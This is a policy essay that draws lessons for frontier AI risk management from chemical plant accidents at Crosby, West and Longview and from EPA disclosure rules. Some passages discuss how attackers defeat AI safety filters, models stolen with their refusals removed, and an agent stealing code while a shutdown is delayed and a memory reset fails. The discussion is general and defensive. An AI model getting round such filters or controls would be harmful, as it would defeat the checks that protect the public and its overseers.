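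Hurricane Harvey flooded parts of the plant with more than five feet of water in late August 2017. The water reached the main transformers at about 2 am on 28 August. Rising water also covered the nitrogen piping and forced workers to switch off the generators. The crew moved about 350,000 pounds of peroxides into nine trailers but could not get three of them to higher ground, where the water would not reach their fuel tanks. Those three burned on 31 August and 1 September. The other six probably kept running, but nobody could safely check them, and emergency officials deliberately burned them on 3 September. Twenty-one people sought medical attention after exposure to the fumes, and more than 200 residents could not go home for a week.

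Arkema's own guidance did not allow credit for a safeguard that the initial event could disable. The team's credits were reasonable for an ordinary power cut, but the study did not mention flooding, so the team never checked the credits against a flood. In the reactor example, if a flood that happens once in 1,000 years stops the cooling and disables every safeguard, it adds 0.001 accidents a year to the 0.0001 already calculated, making the true frequency eleven times the estimate. Adding another safeguard that the flood would also disable would not reduce the number of accidents caused by flooding.

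Long-serving employees at Crosby could not remember more than two feet of water on the site. They regarded Tropical Storm Allison in 2001 as the worst case, but nearby rain gauges recorded only 2.7 inches over two days in that storm, compared with 23 inches in a 1994 storm. A 2007 federal flood map placed the warehouses in the 100-year floodplain. Arkema's insurer also reported the flood risk to the plant manager in September 2016, but he retired a few months later and the interim manager did not know about the report.

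Arkema had changed its policy in 2014 to make its teams consider natural hazards, but the warehouse study was on a five-year cycle and was not due for an update until November 2018. Management of change did not prompt an earlier update, because the company had not changed the warehouses but had only gained access to better information about the risk of flooding.

The CSB doubts that studying flood risk would have been enough to prevent the fires. The civil engineers' standard for new buildings would have put critical equipment at an elevation of 54 feet, but the water reached about 54.5 feet. When the board reran the assessment using Arkema's approach and a flood of that size, the risk fell in the middle category, which calls for considering further measures. But a team that had considered flooding might have realized that the trailers should be on high ground before the storm, which would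 have cost very little.

Neither federal rule mentions floods. The EPA said in 1996 that a properly conducted study would normally consider them, but left them out of its rule to match OSHA's wording. The European Union's Seveso Directive on major chemical accidents has explicitly required companies to assess natural hazards since 2012. Requiring every team to answer a short list of questions would be a modest addition to a rule, and at Crosby it would at least have brought the flood map to the team's attention.

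### What researchers have tried for AI

Frontier developers already test their models and consult experts about possible harms. But *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found only workshops, internal discussions and forecasting exercises in the companies' safety frameworks, and no systematic method for finding hazards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

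Mylius tried out system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, which engineers use in aviation, the car industry and defence. An STPA team studies instructions and feedback between people, organisations and machines, rather than the pipes and vessels that a HAZOP team studies. The analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them, then draws a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system. For every control action, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if it does not happen, happens when it should not, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lasts too long or not long enough. Finally, the analyst works out why each harmful case might occur.

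The trial used a published description of an AI agent doing research inside a company, and treated the theft of confidential code as the loss to prevent. In one scenario it produced, staff detect a problem but delay shutting the system down because they are under commercial pressure and lack the authority to insist. In another, a command to reset the agent's memory fails and nobody checks whether it worked. In both cases a documented safeguard fails, as the generators did at Crosby, and testing the model alone would probably not reveal the weakness.

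This is useful evidence that the method can be applied to AI, but weak evidence that it works better than the alternatives. Mylius worked from a sketch that was never meant to be complete, so he was likely to find things missing from it. He does not claim that other systematic methods would have missed them, and he recommends a trial on a real system using information from its developer. The analysis need not take much work. In a Google pilot on service reliability, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that would probably have been enough to prevent at least four major incidents if they had been found earlier.

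*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) borrows from nuclear power and aviation. A developer would first state how much risk it will tolerate, then set pairs of thresholds. In each pair, one threshold is for a sign of danger, such as a model's score on certain hacking tasks, and the other is for how well the safeguards must work once the model reaches that score. If the safeguards fall short, development would stop until they improve. This resembles the LOPA calculation, since a higher starting risk requires stronger layers of protection to meet the same target.

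Their illustrative tolerance is at most a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That is 10,000 times the yearly frequency in the reactor's target, although the harms differ. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should set the tolerance, as they do for aircraft. Until regulators do, each developer sets its own implicitly through the safeguards it chooses.

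Some developers have also adopted the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain formally introduced it for nuclear power in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) accept that safety cases could help with AI but think that AI researchers have borrowed too little from established practice. In older industries, engineers start the safety case early in design and maintain it until the system goes out of service. AI developers mostly wait until a model is finished, then argue that tests have not shown it to be dangerous. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not merely because they passed flight tests.

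They also warn of "paper safety", in which a company writes the document to confirm a decision it has already made. They suggest that the developer keep a log of known hazards, record what it did about each one, and name a person who accepts the remaining risk. Their criticism is aimed mainly at published research, so it shows less about how companies decide whether to release a model. Their worked example is an outline that covers only two hazards. The comparison with PSM still supports their main point, because a chemical operator has to deal with the team's findings before a new plant starts up, when changing the design is usually cheaper.

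### Whether the sums work without known failure rates

Chemical companies have decades of records on how often valves, pumps and sensors fail, but AI developers have no comparable records for the ways a model might cause a catastrophe. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies a deeper problem: traditional methods assume engineers can specify in advance most of the ways a system can fail. Doing so is much harder for a general-purpose model that people use in thousands of settings.

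Developers can measure some of the missing figures, for example by counting how many harmful requests get past a filter in testing. But the result may not hold outside the test, because attackers learn, unlike the causes of valve failure. Suppose three filters each miss 1 harmful request in 10. If they fail independently, 1 request in 1,000 gets past all three. If the same trick fools all of them, nearly every request that uses it could get through. Even with independent filters, an attacker who makes 1,000 separate attempts has about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once.

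Experts disagree about what to do in the meantime. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five developers' frameworks as they stood in early 2025 and found that none provided for estimating the probabilities of risks. They want developers to publish estimates, even guesses, so that others can challenge them. Mylius thinks that qualitative judgement may suit such risks better because data are sparse, and Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for AI.

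The objection is strong against using a LOPA figure to prove that a model is safe, because a claim that an AI catastrophe will happen less than once in 100,000 years would have almost no evidence behind it. But most hazard analysis needs no failure rates, so the objection is much weaker against the practice as a whole. A HAZOP uses none, and the PSM standard requires only a qualitative evaluation. Crosby's team had company databases and plant experience for estimating frequencies, and it still missed the flood because nobody put it on the list. An AI developer can list its scenarios, record which safeguards it relies on in each, and ask what could disable several at once. Published guesses would also help, as long as they come with wide ranges and nobody treats them as measurements.

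### Whether a five-year cycle can suit AI

A five-year review would be far too slow for models that change within months. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest commentary, argues for this reason that industries with slow-changing technology are probably the wrong industries to copy. It prefers finance, where one person is responsible for each type of risk and these people meet regularly to discuss new threats.

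PSM requires plants to update the hazard analysis at least every five years, and management of change also requires a review before each alteration, however soon it follows the last one. For AI, this would mean a review before a developer retrains a model, connects it to new tools, gives it access to more data or removes a safeguard. Most reviews could be short if the developer already had a good analysis to update. Campos and colleagues note that developers can do much of the work, including the scenarios and thresholds, before the final training run, which leaves mainly testing for the end.

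The workload is a problem. Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, interviewed eight people who worked on or taught about complex systems. Some said that existing methods were too slow for modern software development, and one complained that the work had to start again as soon as it was finished. The group was small and was interviewed before the current generation of models, but the pressure on developers to release quickly has hardly eased. The interviews also suggested that companies do formal hazard analysis mostly where regulation requires it, so developers are unlikely to solve the problem unprompted.

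A rule for AI would also need a different exemption. A model retrained to the same specification may not behave like its predecessor, whereas a new valve that meets the old specification will behave like the old valve. It would be safest to exempt only changes that leave the model, its tools and its safeguards as they were. Crosby suggests new information about an unchanged system as a further trigger. The risk increases if someone publishes a technique that defeats a developer's filters, even though the developer has changed nothing.

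### What the AI laws leave to the developer

None of the AI laws prescribes a method. Jackson and colleagues note that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both leave the details of risk assessment largely undefined. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them, and experts disagree about which methods qualify. A developer can therefore comply either by conducting a HAZOP-style search through every part of its system or by holding a few meetings.

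The statutes do not specify who must take part either, so a developer need not include someone who runs the system day to day or someone trained in hazard analysis. This matters because companies may define the relevant expertise too narrowly. One of Martelaro's interviewees said colleagues left a designer out of hazard discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title."

The laws require just as little of developers after an assessment. Developers must describe how they reduce catastrophic risks, but no statute requires them to record each finding, schedule the work and document why they rejected a recommendation. California requires a new public report when a developer deploys a substantially modified model, and New York's amended act has a similar requirement. The developer largely decides what counts as substantial, and neither law requires a written safety review before every change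 to a model's tools or safeguards. Signatories to the EU's voluntary Code commit to more, including qualified evaluation teams and updated risk reports.

The lack of an agreed method is a good reason not to write one into law yet, but the law could still include the other three duties. OSHA lets chemical operators choose among six methods, yet still specifies who must be on the team, what operators must do with the team's findings and when they must revisit the analysis.

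## Filing a plan with the regulator and showing it to the public

A plant keeps its full hazard analysis and sends the government at most a summary. The PSM standard requires no filing, and the risk management plan that the EPA receives under the RMP rule summarises the analysis in a few entries. For the reactor in the last section, an official would see that the team had used HAZOP, when it finished, and that it had identified a runaway reaction as a major hazard. The plan would omit the team's finding that there was no safeguard against too much cooling.

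### The parts of a risk management plan

Each site files a single plan for all its covered processes. The eCFR's *Risk Management Plan* lists what must go into it.

| Part | What the operator files |
|---|---|
| Executive summary | A short account of the site, its chemicals, its safety policies and any planned improvements |
| Registration | Location, contacts, chemicals and quantities, Program level, and the date of the last government safety inspection |
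| Release scenarios | The worst case and, for Programs 2 and 3, at least one more likely release, with the distance each could reach |
| Five-year accident history | Each serious release from a covered process |
| Prevention programme | The main results of the hazard analysis, and dates for training, maintenance, audits and other safety work |
| Emergency response | Whether the plant's own staff respond to a release, the local organisations involved, and dates of exercises |
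| Certification | A signed statement about the plan's accuracy |

The prevention part of the plan is the closest the EPA comes to seeing the plant's safety work, and much of it consists of dates. For a Program 3 process, the operator gives the dates of the latest operating procedure review, equipment inspection and compliance audit, among others. These dates can expose neglect, such as procedures that were last reviewed nine years ago. They reveal little about the quality of the work, and an operator can complete every field even if the study behind the plan was poor.

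The 2024 amendments added a more informative requirement that operators list any recommendations they declined on natural hazards, loss of power and the position of buildings, and justify each refusal. Those subjects would have been relevant at Crosby, where floodwater cut the power, and at Louisville, where the control room stood next to the reactors. In February 2026, the EPA proposed dropping this requirement.

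The accident history covers releases that caused deaths, injuries or significant property damage on site, or that are known to have caused harm off site, including evacuations. It does not include near misses. For each release, the operator reports the chemical and quantity, the weather, the initiating event and contributing factors if known, and any changes made after the investigation.

For Programs 2 and 3, the signer then certifies that the plan is true, accurate and complete to the best of their knowledge "after reasonable inquiry". A Program 1 operator makes the stronger claim that its worst-case release would not reach the public and that no further measures are needed to prevent harm outside the site.

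The operator must update the whole plan at least every five years. Some events require action sooner:

- When a listed chemical first exceeds its threshold in a process, the operator must update the plan by that date.
- The operator has six months to update it after a change that requires a new hazard analysis, moves a process to another Program level, or could at least double or halve the distance a release would travel.
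- After a serious accident, the operator has six months to add it to the history.
- A new emergency contact must appear within one month.

The EPA can audit a plan and order corrections. According to the eCFR, the agency may choose sites by their accident record, their location or the amount of chemical they hold, or at random. The operator has 90 days to answer the agency's preliminary findings and must explain any it rejects. An operator that does not revise its plan after a final decision violates the rule.

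### A worst-case release from a chlorine railcar

The rule fixes most of the assumptions in the worst-case scenario, so that an operator cannot make a dangerous site look safe by choosing mild ones. Suppose a water treatment plant draws its chlorine from a 90-ton railcar connected to its pipes. The operator must assume that the whole contents escape as gas in 10 minutes:

90 tons × 2,000 pounds = 180,000 pounds

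180,000 pounds ÷ 10 minutes = 18,000 pounds per minute

The gas escapes at ground level on a calm night, when a cloud thins out slowly, in a wind of 1.5 metres per second, about walking pace. The operator may assume that a passive barrier, such as an enclosing building, limits the release if the barrier would survive the accident. It may not assume the same of equipment that has to start working, such as a scrubber or an automatic valve. Bhopal is a good reason for this restriction, because the plant had a scrubber and a flare and neither stopped the gas.

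The operator then works out how far the cloud would travel before the chlorine thinned to 0.0087 milligrams per litre of air, or about three parts per million. Nearly everyone could breathe that concentration for up to an hour without serious lasting harm. The EPA's *Risk Management Program Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2009) provides tables for this step. In its general tables for heavy gases, the nearest entry is for a release of 20,000 pounds a minute and a concentration of 0.0075 milligrams per litre. The distance for that entry is more than 25 miles in both open country and cities. The tables stop at 25 miles, so an operator using them would report 25 miles.

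Chlorine also has its own table, which gives shorter distances in cities. Operators with a 90-ton rail car in a built-up area have typically reported about 14 miles.

To estimate the population, the operator draws a circle around the railcar with the reported distance as its radius and uses census data to count the residents inside. A 14-mile radius gives an area of about 616 square miles. At 2,000 people per square mile, the operator would report 1.2 million residents, or 3.9 million with a 25-mile radius. The operator must also note any schools, hospitals, prisons and large workplaces inside the circle.

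The wind would carry the gas in one direction, so most people in the circle would never be exposed to it, and these figures should not be read as forecasts of casualties. At 1.5 metres per second, the cloud would need more than four hours to travel 14 miles, and the weather would have to stay the same for it to get that far. The EPA's guidance compares its tables with two computer models, and the tables give longer distances. For 10,000 pounds of ethylene oxide, the table gives 3.6 miles and the models give 2.2 and 2.7. For a spill of acrylonitrile, the table gives 2.9 miles and the models give 1.3 and 1.0. Operators may use any recognised model, so two plants with identical railcars can report quite different distances.

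The scenario can also understate the danger, because it covers only the largest single vessel. If the plant replaced its railcar with 90 one-ton containers, its worst-case release would fall from 18,000 pounds a minute to 200, even though the site would still hold as much chlorine. Most of that improvement is real, since one broken valve would release far less gas. But a fire or flood could damage many containers at once, and the operator would not have to report that case.

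For Programs 2 and 3, the alternative scenario is somewhat more realistic. The operator chooses a more likely accident, such as a split transfer hose, whose effects would still reach people outside the fence, if such an accident exists. The operator may assume typical weather and account for active safeguards that would survive the event. Emergency planners probably learn more from this scenario, but the operator has much more freedom in choosing it.

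The fixed worst case is crude but useful. An operator can't avoid it by arguing that a total release is improbable, and an outsider who knows the size of the vessel can check the calculation. The operator can also use it to see how much a smaller vessel would reduce the worst case.

### What West Fertilizer's plan left out

West Fertilizer stored and sold farm chemicals in the small town of West, Texas. Its risk management plan described a leak of anhydrous ammonia, a listed toxic gas that farmers use as fertiliser. The plan did not mention the site's ammonium nitrate, a solid fertiliser that can explode in a fire.

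On the evening of 17 April 2013, a fire started in the building where the company kept the ammonium nitrate. About 20 minutes after the first report, while volunteer firefighters were fighting the fire, roughly 30 tons of the fertiliser exploded. The blast killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260. It wrecked a nursing home, an apartment building and schools that the town had let people build around the site. Federal fire investigators later concluded that someone had set the fire deliberately, but the CSB did not determine its cause.

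The omission did not break the RMP rule, because the plan covers listed chemicals and the EPA's current list has never included ammonium nitrate. The company had reported its stock to the state under the 1986 right-to-know law. But an inventory entry gives a quantity and a location, and the firefighters did not understand that the material could detonate.

A firefighter or neighbour who read the plan would have learned about the ammonia and could reasonably have concluded that it was the main danger. A form that looks complete can therefore mislead people more than no form at all. The American AI laws carry a similar risk. According to CSIS, they all cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that an AI commits with little human control, and most also cover loss of control over the AI. A developer could address each of these thoroughly and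 still omit large-scale manipulation of the public, which the European rules cover.

### The 1999 law and the reading rooms

The EPA intended to publish the first plans, due in June 1999, on the internet, including their worst-case scenarios. The FBI and the chemical industry objected that a searchable national database of these scenarios would help terrorists choose targets. In August, Congress passed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, which also exempted many fuels from the RMP rule.

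The act restricted access to the release scenarios and required two studies. The Justice Department reported in April 2000 that collecting scattered public facts in one place would help criminals find and compare targets. The EPA found that disclosure would probably reduce the number and severity of accidents. As a compromise, the government lets the public read the scenarios on paper in federal reading rooms, where visitors may take notes but not copies. They can see the scenarios for ten plants anywhere in the country, and for any plant whose danger zone reaches the area where they live or work.

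The EPA concedes in its latest proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), that the reading rooms are few, even in large states, and generally far from the communities at risk. It also admits that it restricted the whole database for years, although Congress had restricted only the scenarios. Until 2024, someone who wanted a plant's accident history usually had to visit a reading room, ask a state or local official, or file a request under the Freedom of Information Act.

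People can also learn about the scenarios from the plant itself, if it chooses to release them, or from an EPA online service that tells them whether an accident at a plant with a plan could affect a given address. This is a sensible compromise, since residents can find out about the danger without the agency publishing a national list.

### The disclosure clauses of the 2024 rule

The EPA has repeatedly changed how much more plants must disclose. In 2017 it required them to give chemical hazard information to anyone who asked, then withdrew the requirement in 2019, citing the Justice Department's study. The 2024 rule restored it for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of the plant.

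Under the 2024 clauses, a plant must answer a request for information from the public within 45 days. It must provide the names of its regulated chemicals, their safety data sheets, its five-year accident history, a summary of its emergency arrangements, its planned exercises and the safety recommendations it declined. It must also advertise that people can ask for this information and supply it in other languages common in the area. A separate clause requires a public meeting within 90 days of an accident that affects people outside the fence. Plants don't have to comply with most of the new disclosure duties until May 2027, so the EPA may repeal them before they take effect.

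The agency chose six miles because 90 percent of worst-case distances for toxic chemicals fall within it. The worst-case distance for the chlorine railcar is 14 miles. A six-mile circle covers less than a fifth of the area of a 14-mile one, so most of the people the operator counts in its plan would have no right to ask about the plan unless they worked or spent time closer to the plant.

In March 2024, the EPA also launched an online Public Data Tool that let people search most of the plans' contents, but not the scenarios. Jacobin's *Trump’s EPA Has Made It Harder to Track Toxic Chemical Plants* (2025) reported that the agency quietly shut the tool down in April 2025, after industry lobbyists asked for it to be removed. According to the EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information*, the tool was still offline in July 2026 and the agency had not yet issued a final rule.

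A map run by a private group, the Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters, has partly replaced the tool. The Environmental Protection Network's *Public Resource* says the map shows the plants and how close they are to schools and hospitals. The locations are therefore still public, but with the tool taken down, residents depend on volunteers for information that the government already holds.

In February 2026, the EPA proposed ending the plants' duty to answer requests. The agency would instead publish most of the same information through a modified version of the tool. The new version would have no map, and people could search it only by county or facility name. Plants would no longer have to disclose declined recommendations or provide translations. The EPA estimated that the existing information-sharing duties cost $12.8 million a year. It also invited comments on taking the tool offline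 permanently, but noted that this might violate the Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to post records that people request repeatedly.

The proposal is an improvement in part, because a resident would not have to identify the right plant, prove a connection to the area and wait 45 days. But someone who does not know a plant's name would have to search a whole county's list, without a map showing which sites are close. The EPA would refer people with further questions to the local emergency planning committees set up under the 1986 law. In a 2023 survey, about a third of those committees were inactive or of unknown status.

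The evidence for the security restrictions is thin. The EPA says it knows of no new data connecting disclosure of this information with crime. Researchers who collected 84 deliberate attacks on chemical and petrochemical sites, excluding pipelines and transport, found no terrorist attack on a North American plant after the 1970s. This does not show that full disclosure would be safe, because the scenarios have been available only in reading rooms for nearly the whole life of the programme. But it weakens the case for hiding accident histories and emergency contacts, which would be of little use to an attacker.

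The case for disclosure also has limits. Reviews of research on public education about disasters found that it improves knowledge and intention to act, but it is much harder to establish whether this education has saved lives in a chemical accident.

### What frontier developers publish

AI developers publish two main kinds of document. One is a safety framework that covers the whole company, and the other covers a particular model. The laws differ on what the model document contains and who receives it.

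California's SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, give the results, and disclose how involved outside evaluators were. New York's amended RAISE Act follows the same pattern.

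In Europe, a company that signs the Code of Practice sends a Model Report to the AI Office before it puts a model on the market. The report describes the model, explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, and documents the evaluations and safeguards that support that judgement, including random samples of the model's test outputs. The company must also state the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. It must generally update the report for its most capable models at least every six months.

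| | Risk management plan | SB 53 and RAISE | EU Model Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the full version | The EPA | Nobody, if the developer redacts | The AI Office |
| What the public sees | Most of it in principle, with scenarios in reading rooms | The published version | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce the risk |
| When it is due | When a chemical exceeds its threshold, then every five years | At each new or substantially modified model | Before release, then usually every six months |
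| Prescribed worst case | Yes | No | No |
| History of past accidents | Yes, five years | No | No |

The AI documents are better than chemical risk management plans in some respects. They appear much more often, and a good one explains how the company reached its decision, whereas a risk management plan may give only the date of a review. Risk management plans are easier to compare because thousands of plants fill in the same fields, so an official can sort the plans by quantity, distance or number of accidents. Each AI developer chooses its own headings and measures, so safety frameworks can't be sorted this way.

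Redaction works differently in chemical safety and AI. A chemical operator who wants to keep part of a plan confidential must send the EPA both the redacted and unredacted versions, submit evidence for each confidentiality claim and have a responsible person certify that evidence. Some entries can never be confidential, including the accident history and how far away a worst-case release would be dangerous. The EPA can therefore read what is withheld from the public and reject weak claims.

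SB 53 lets a developer redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. It doesn't have to send that text to the state, though it must send separate confidential summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. California officials will usually read the same redacted document as everyone else, and they would need to open an investigation to find out whether the developer had removed a dangerous finding or an embarrassing one.

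### Whether reading rooms would suit AI findings

The 1999 compromise rests on the sound idea of withholding the parts of a document that could help an attacker and publishing the rest. For AI, this would mean withholding the wording of a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, the steps of a biological test, and the weak points in a company's protection of its model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). The public could still learn that a safeguard failed, how often, who tested it and what the company did about it.

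The reading room itself would work badly for AI. A worst-case scenario shows where an accident would do the most harm but does not explain how to cause one, and much of it is easy to reconstruct. Anyone who knows that a plant has a 90-ton chlorine railcar can repeat the calculation above. A working method for defeating a model's safeguards, however, is itself the means of attack. A visitor may be able to copy it onto one page of notes, and anyone with an account could use it from another country the same day.

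People near a chlorine railcar have a special claim to see the accident scenario because the gas would reach them, and they can use it to plan an escape. A frontier model has no equivalent group of nearby residents, so where people live does not help decide who should see detailed findings about it. The people who can use those findings are government evaluators, independent researchers and other developers whose models may have the same weakness. These groups need secure access under agreed conditions, which is closer to how the government handles classified research than to a public reading room.

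Many AI findings also stop being sensitive sooner than a plant's location does. Once a developer has blocked an attack, it can often publish the details safely, as software companies commonly do after fixing a security flaw. A law could therefore give each redaction an expiry date and require the developer to justify any extension. Some material would need much longer protection, especially biological findings and weaknesses in models whose weights anyone can download. The developer of such a model cannot fix the copies other people already have.

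The strongest objection to a confidential tier is that companies and officials will put too much in it. The EPA restricted more of its own database than the statute covered. A rule for AI should therefore list the items that developers must always publish, as the RMP rule does. It should also require developers to send the unredacted version to a regulator with enough technical staff to challenge the redactions. In Europe, the AI Office already receives the full Model Report, but California and New York would need to add this requirement.

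### A standard scenario and an incident history for AI

None of the AI laws has an equivalent of the ten-minute release. CSIS found that the American texts define a catastrophe by its size, with thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They do not specify which event developers must analyse or which safeguards they must assume have failed. One company can therefore test its model with every filter running while another tests with none, and a reader may not notice the difference.

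A standard scenario could assume that someone has stolen the model and removed its refusals. Independent testers would then measure how much the model helped people of a stated skill level complete a fixed set of biology and hacking tasks. As in the chlorine calculation, the developer could not count active safeguards. It would report a second result with the safeguards on, corresponding to the alternative scenario. Some developers already test versions of their models that do not refuse requests, so the practical change would be to use the same tasks and conditions across companies.

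These tests would let a regulator compare models and see how much each one depends on its filters, which the published frameworks do not reliably show. They would not produce a distance or a population. No table converts success on a hacking task into the number of people harmed, and writing one now would be mostly guesswork. Testers would have to replace the tasks regularly as models improve and keep some of them secret.

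An incident history would be easier to introduce. California and New York require developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, but a developer need not list its earlier incidents in its report on a new model. A customer or researcher therefore cannot tell from the report whether the company's previous safeguards failed. The history could follow the chemical format with few changes, describing what happened, the consequences, the contributing factors and what the company changed afterwards. Developers could withhold the details of an attack that still works, but they would have to disclose that an incident occurred.

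A standard form would still have the weakness of West Fertilizer's plan, because it would cover only the hazards that the people who wrote it had thought of. One remedy is to require each developer to name the most serious hazard that the other questions do not cover. West's honest answer would have been ammonium nitrate, if someone at the company understood that it could explode.

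## Warnings found before an accident and who must be told

A risk management plan can be five years old, and operators find new problems between filings through inspections, audits and staff complaints. Under American chemical law, they are expected to fix these problems but seldom have to tell a regulator. Managers at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, knew for ten months that a tank might fail, but no law required them to tell the government before it failed and killed 11 workers.

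### Ten months of warnings at Longview

Nippon Dynawave Packaging's mill breaks down wood chips with white liquor, a caustic solution that burns skin and corrodes steel. The company kept the liquor at about 200°F in two tanks, one of which, G Tank, dated from 1987 and could hold 1.2 million gallons. According to the CSB's *Fatal Tank Failure at Nippon Dynawave Packaging Company* (2026), G Tank stood in a courtyard between workshops and offices, with nothing around it to contain a spill. An engineer who had worked on the tank when it was new told the CSB that the mill's previous owner put it there because "that was the available area".

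In July 2025 an inspection contractor measured the tank's walls from outside with ultrasound. The lower part of the tank had thinned below the minimum needed to safely hold the liquid and carry the tank's own weight. The contractor reported that the tank was "not fit for continued service" unless the company repaired it, and recommended an internal inspection and repairs to three of the five rings of steel plate that made up the walls.

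Under API 653, the American Petroleum Institute's standard for such tanks, the company could repair the walls, keep less liquid in the tank or retire it. Keeping less liquid would have been the quickest option. Pressure at the bottom of a tank is proportional to the depth of the liquid, so filling it to 45 percent instead of 90 halves the pressure on the lowest plates. Managers discussed the options and took none, according to *Nippon Dynawave faces $10 million in state penalties* (2026), a release from Washington's Department of Labor & Industries (L&I), which enforces workplace safety in the state. The company instead ordered two more external inspections, in October 2025 and February 2026, and both found the same thinning. KIRO 7's *Those days are done* (2026), citing the state's findings, reported that the tank ran at or above 60 percent of capacity from August until it failed.

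Shortly before 2 am on 26 May 2026, a fault elsewhere in the mill forced operators to reduce and later stop the flow of liquor out of G Tank. Liquor kept flowing in, and by 6:22 the tank was about 90 percent full. The mill relied on its two tanks to hold liquor whenever another unit stopped without warning, so G Tank was likely to be fullest when something else had already gone wrong.

The tank burst at 7:09 a.m., while the day shift waited for its morning meetings, and released about 900,000 gallons of white liquor. The wave killed all eight people in the electrical workshop, two in the mechanical workshop and one in the courtyard. The company's radio call for medical help did not mention white liquor. One volunteer responder mistook a pool of it for water, waded in and was seriously burned. The CSB counted nine injured survivors, and L&I counts 12.

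L&I concluded that the walls were too thin for the pressure and that failure was inevitable. The CSB has not yet settled on a cause and expects to publish its full report in spring 2027 (OPB, *Longview paper mill slapped with $10M in state fines*, 2026). The company's president objected that the CSB's August update left out important facts about what the company had done (Rush and Neumann, *Longview chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure*, 2026). One such fact may be that the tank was due for replacement the following year, as a maintenance supervisor told sheriff's deputies (Neumann, *Records show ruptured tank at Longview paper mill was being worked on*, 2026). That could explain why managers put off an expensive repair, but they could still have lowered the level in the tank while they waited.

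### The rules that applied to G Tank

Neither federal chemical rule covered the tank, because white liquor is on neither agency's list. The EPA's general duty clause also fit poorly, because it concerns releases into the air and this was a flood of liquid. The main duty came from Washington State, which enforces workplace safety through its own OSHA-approved programme. Employers there must find and control recognised hazards, including those from storage tanks.

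That duty did not bring an inspector to the site or a report to an official. *WA agencies lacked role inspecting failed chemical tank in Longview mill disaster* (Ford, 2026) reports that no state agency was responsible for inspecting the tank. L&I could check whether the company was assessing its hazards, but it did not inspect storage tanks. The Department of Ecology oversaw the mill's air and water permits and its hazardous waste, but not the strength of its tanks. If the tank had been underground, the department would have inspected it at least every three years to protect groundwater.

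Washington treats boilers and pressurised tanks differently from unpressurised tanks. L&I (2026) lists 303 boilers and pressurised tanks at the Longview site, with more than 720 inspections in five years. State-certified private inspectors do the work, mostly for an insurance company, and send their reports to L&I. G Tank was not pressurised, so its contractor sent the inspection report only to the mill. The state therefore had no inspection data on G Tank, which an expert had called unfit for service.

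If the PSM standard had applied, Nippon Dynawave would have been breaking a specific rule within weeks of the first report. The standard requires an operator to correct equipment outside acceptable limits before using it again, or to take interim measures that keep the process safe until the repair. But it does not require the operator to send the inspection report to OSHA, so the agency would still have needed a visit or a tip to find out.

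After the accident, L&I used the state's general duty to fine the company $9.18 million, the largest workplace safety penalty in the agency's history, and referred the case for possible prosecution. Kentucky's penalties at Louisville, under a similar duty, came to $7,000. L&I had the advantage of documents proving that managers knew of the danger. The company had also adopted API 653 in its own procedures, so L&I could cite a standard the company already accepted. L&I counted each of the 43 weeks of continued operation as a separate violation. The company has 15 working days to appeal.

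Jeff Wilson, the Republican state senator for Longview, plans to introduce a bill in January 2027 that would have the state oversee above-ground chemical tanks. OPB's *Washington lawmaker proposes paper mill tank regulation after deadly Longview disaster* (2026) quotes Marissa Baker of the University of Washington, who thinks the bill should cover other industries with large tanks as well as paper mills. Meanwhile, L&I is reviewing tank records and unfinished repairs at the state's other pulp and paper mills, under a programme it described in *Labor & Industries opens inspections at Washington's two other kraft paper mills* (2026).

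Inspectors had already found the danger in G Tank three times, but nobody had a duty to send their findings to somebody who could order the company to act. Washington already runs such a reporting system for boilers. More inspections would probably find more bad tanks too. L&I cited the company for failing to inspect 14 tanks internally or to deal with problems found in external inspections.

### Audits, workers' rights and complaints

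American chemical law provides four ways for a bad finding to reach people beyond the managers who receive it, but only the last leads directly to a regulator.

| Channel | Who learns of the finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | The company | The auditor can be an employee |
| Third-party audit | The company and its board | Usually follows an accident |
| Workers' access to safety records | Employees and their representatives | They have to know what to ask for |
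| Complaint to a safety agency | The regulator | Depends on a worker who knows and is willing to speak |

Both the PSM standard and the RMP rule require a compliance audit at least every three years. Someone who knows the process checks whether the plant is following the rule and writes a report. The operator must respond to each finding, record that it has corrected the deficiencies and keep the two latest reports. It does not have to send these reports to the government. An audit can reveal that a plant is not carrying out its written maintenance programme, but a three-year interval is too long to catch a tank that may fail in ten months.

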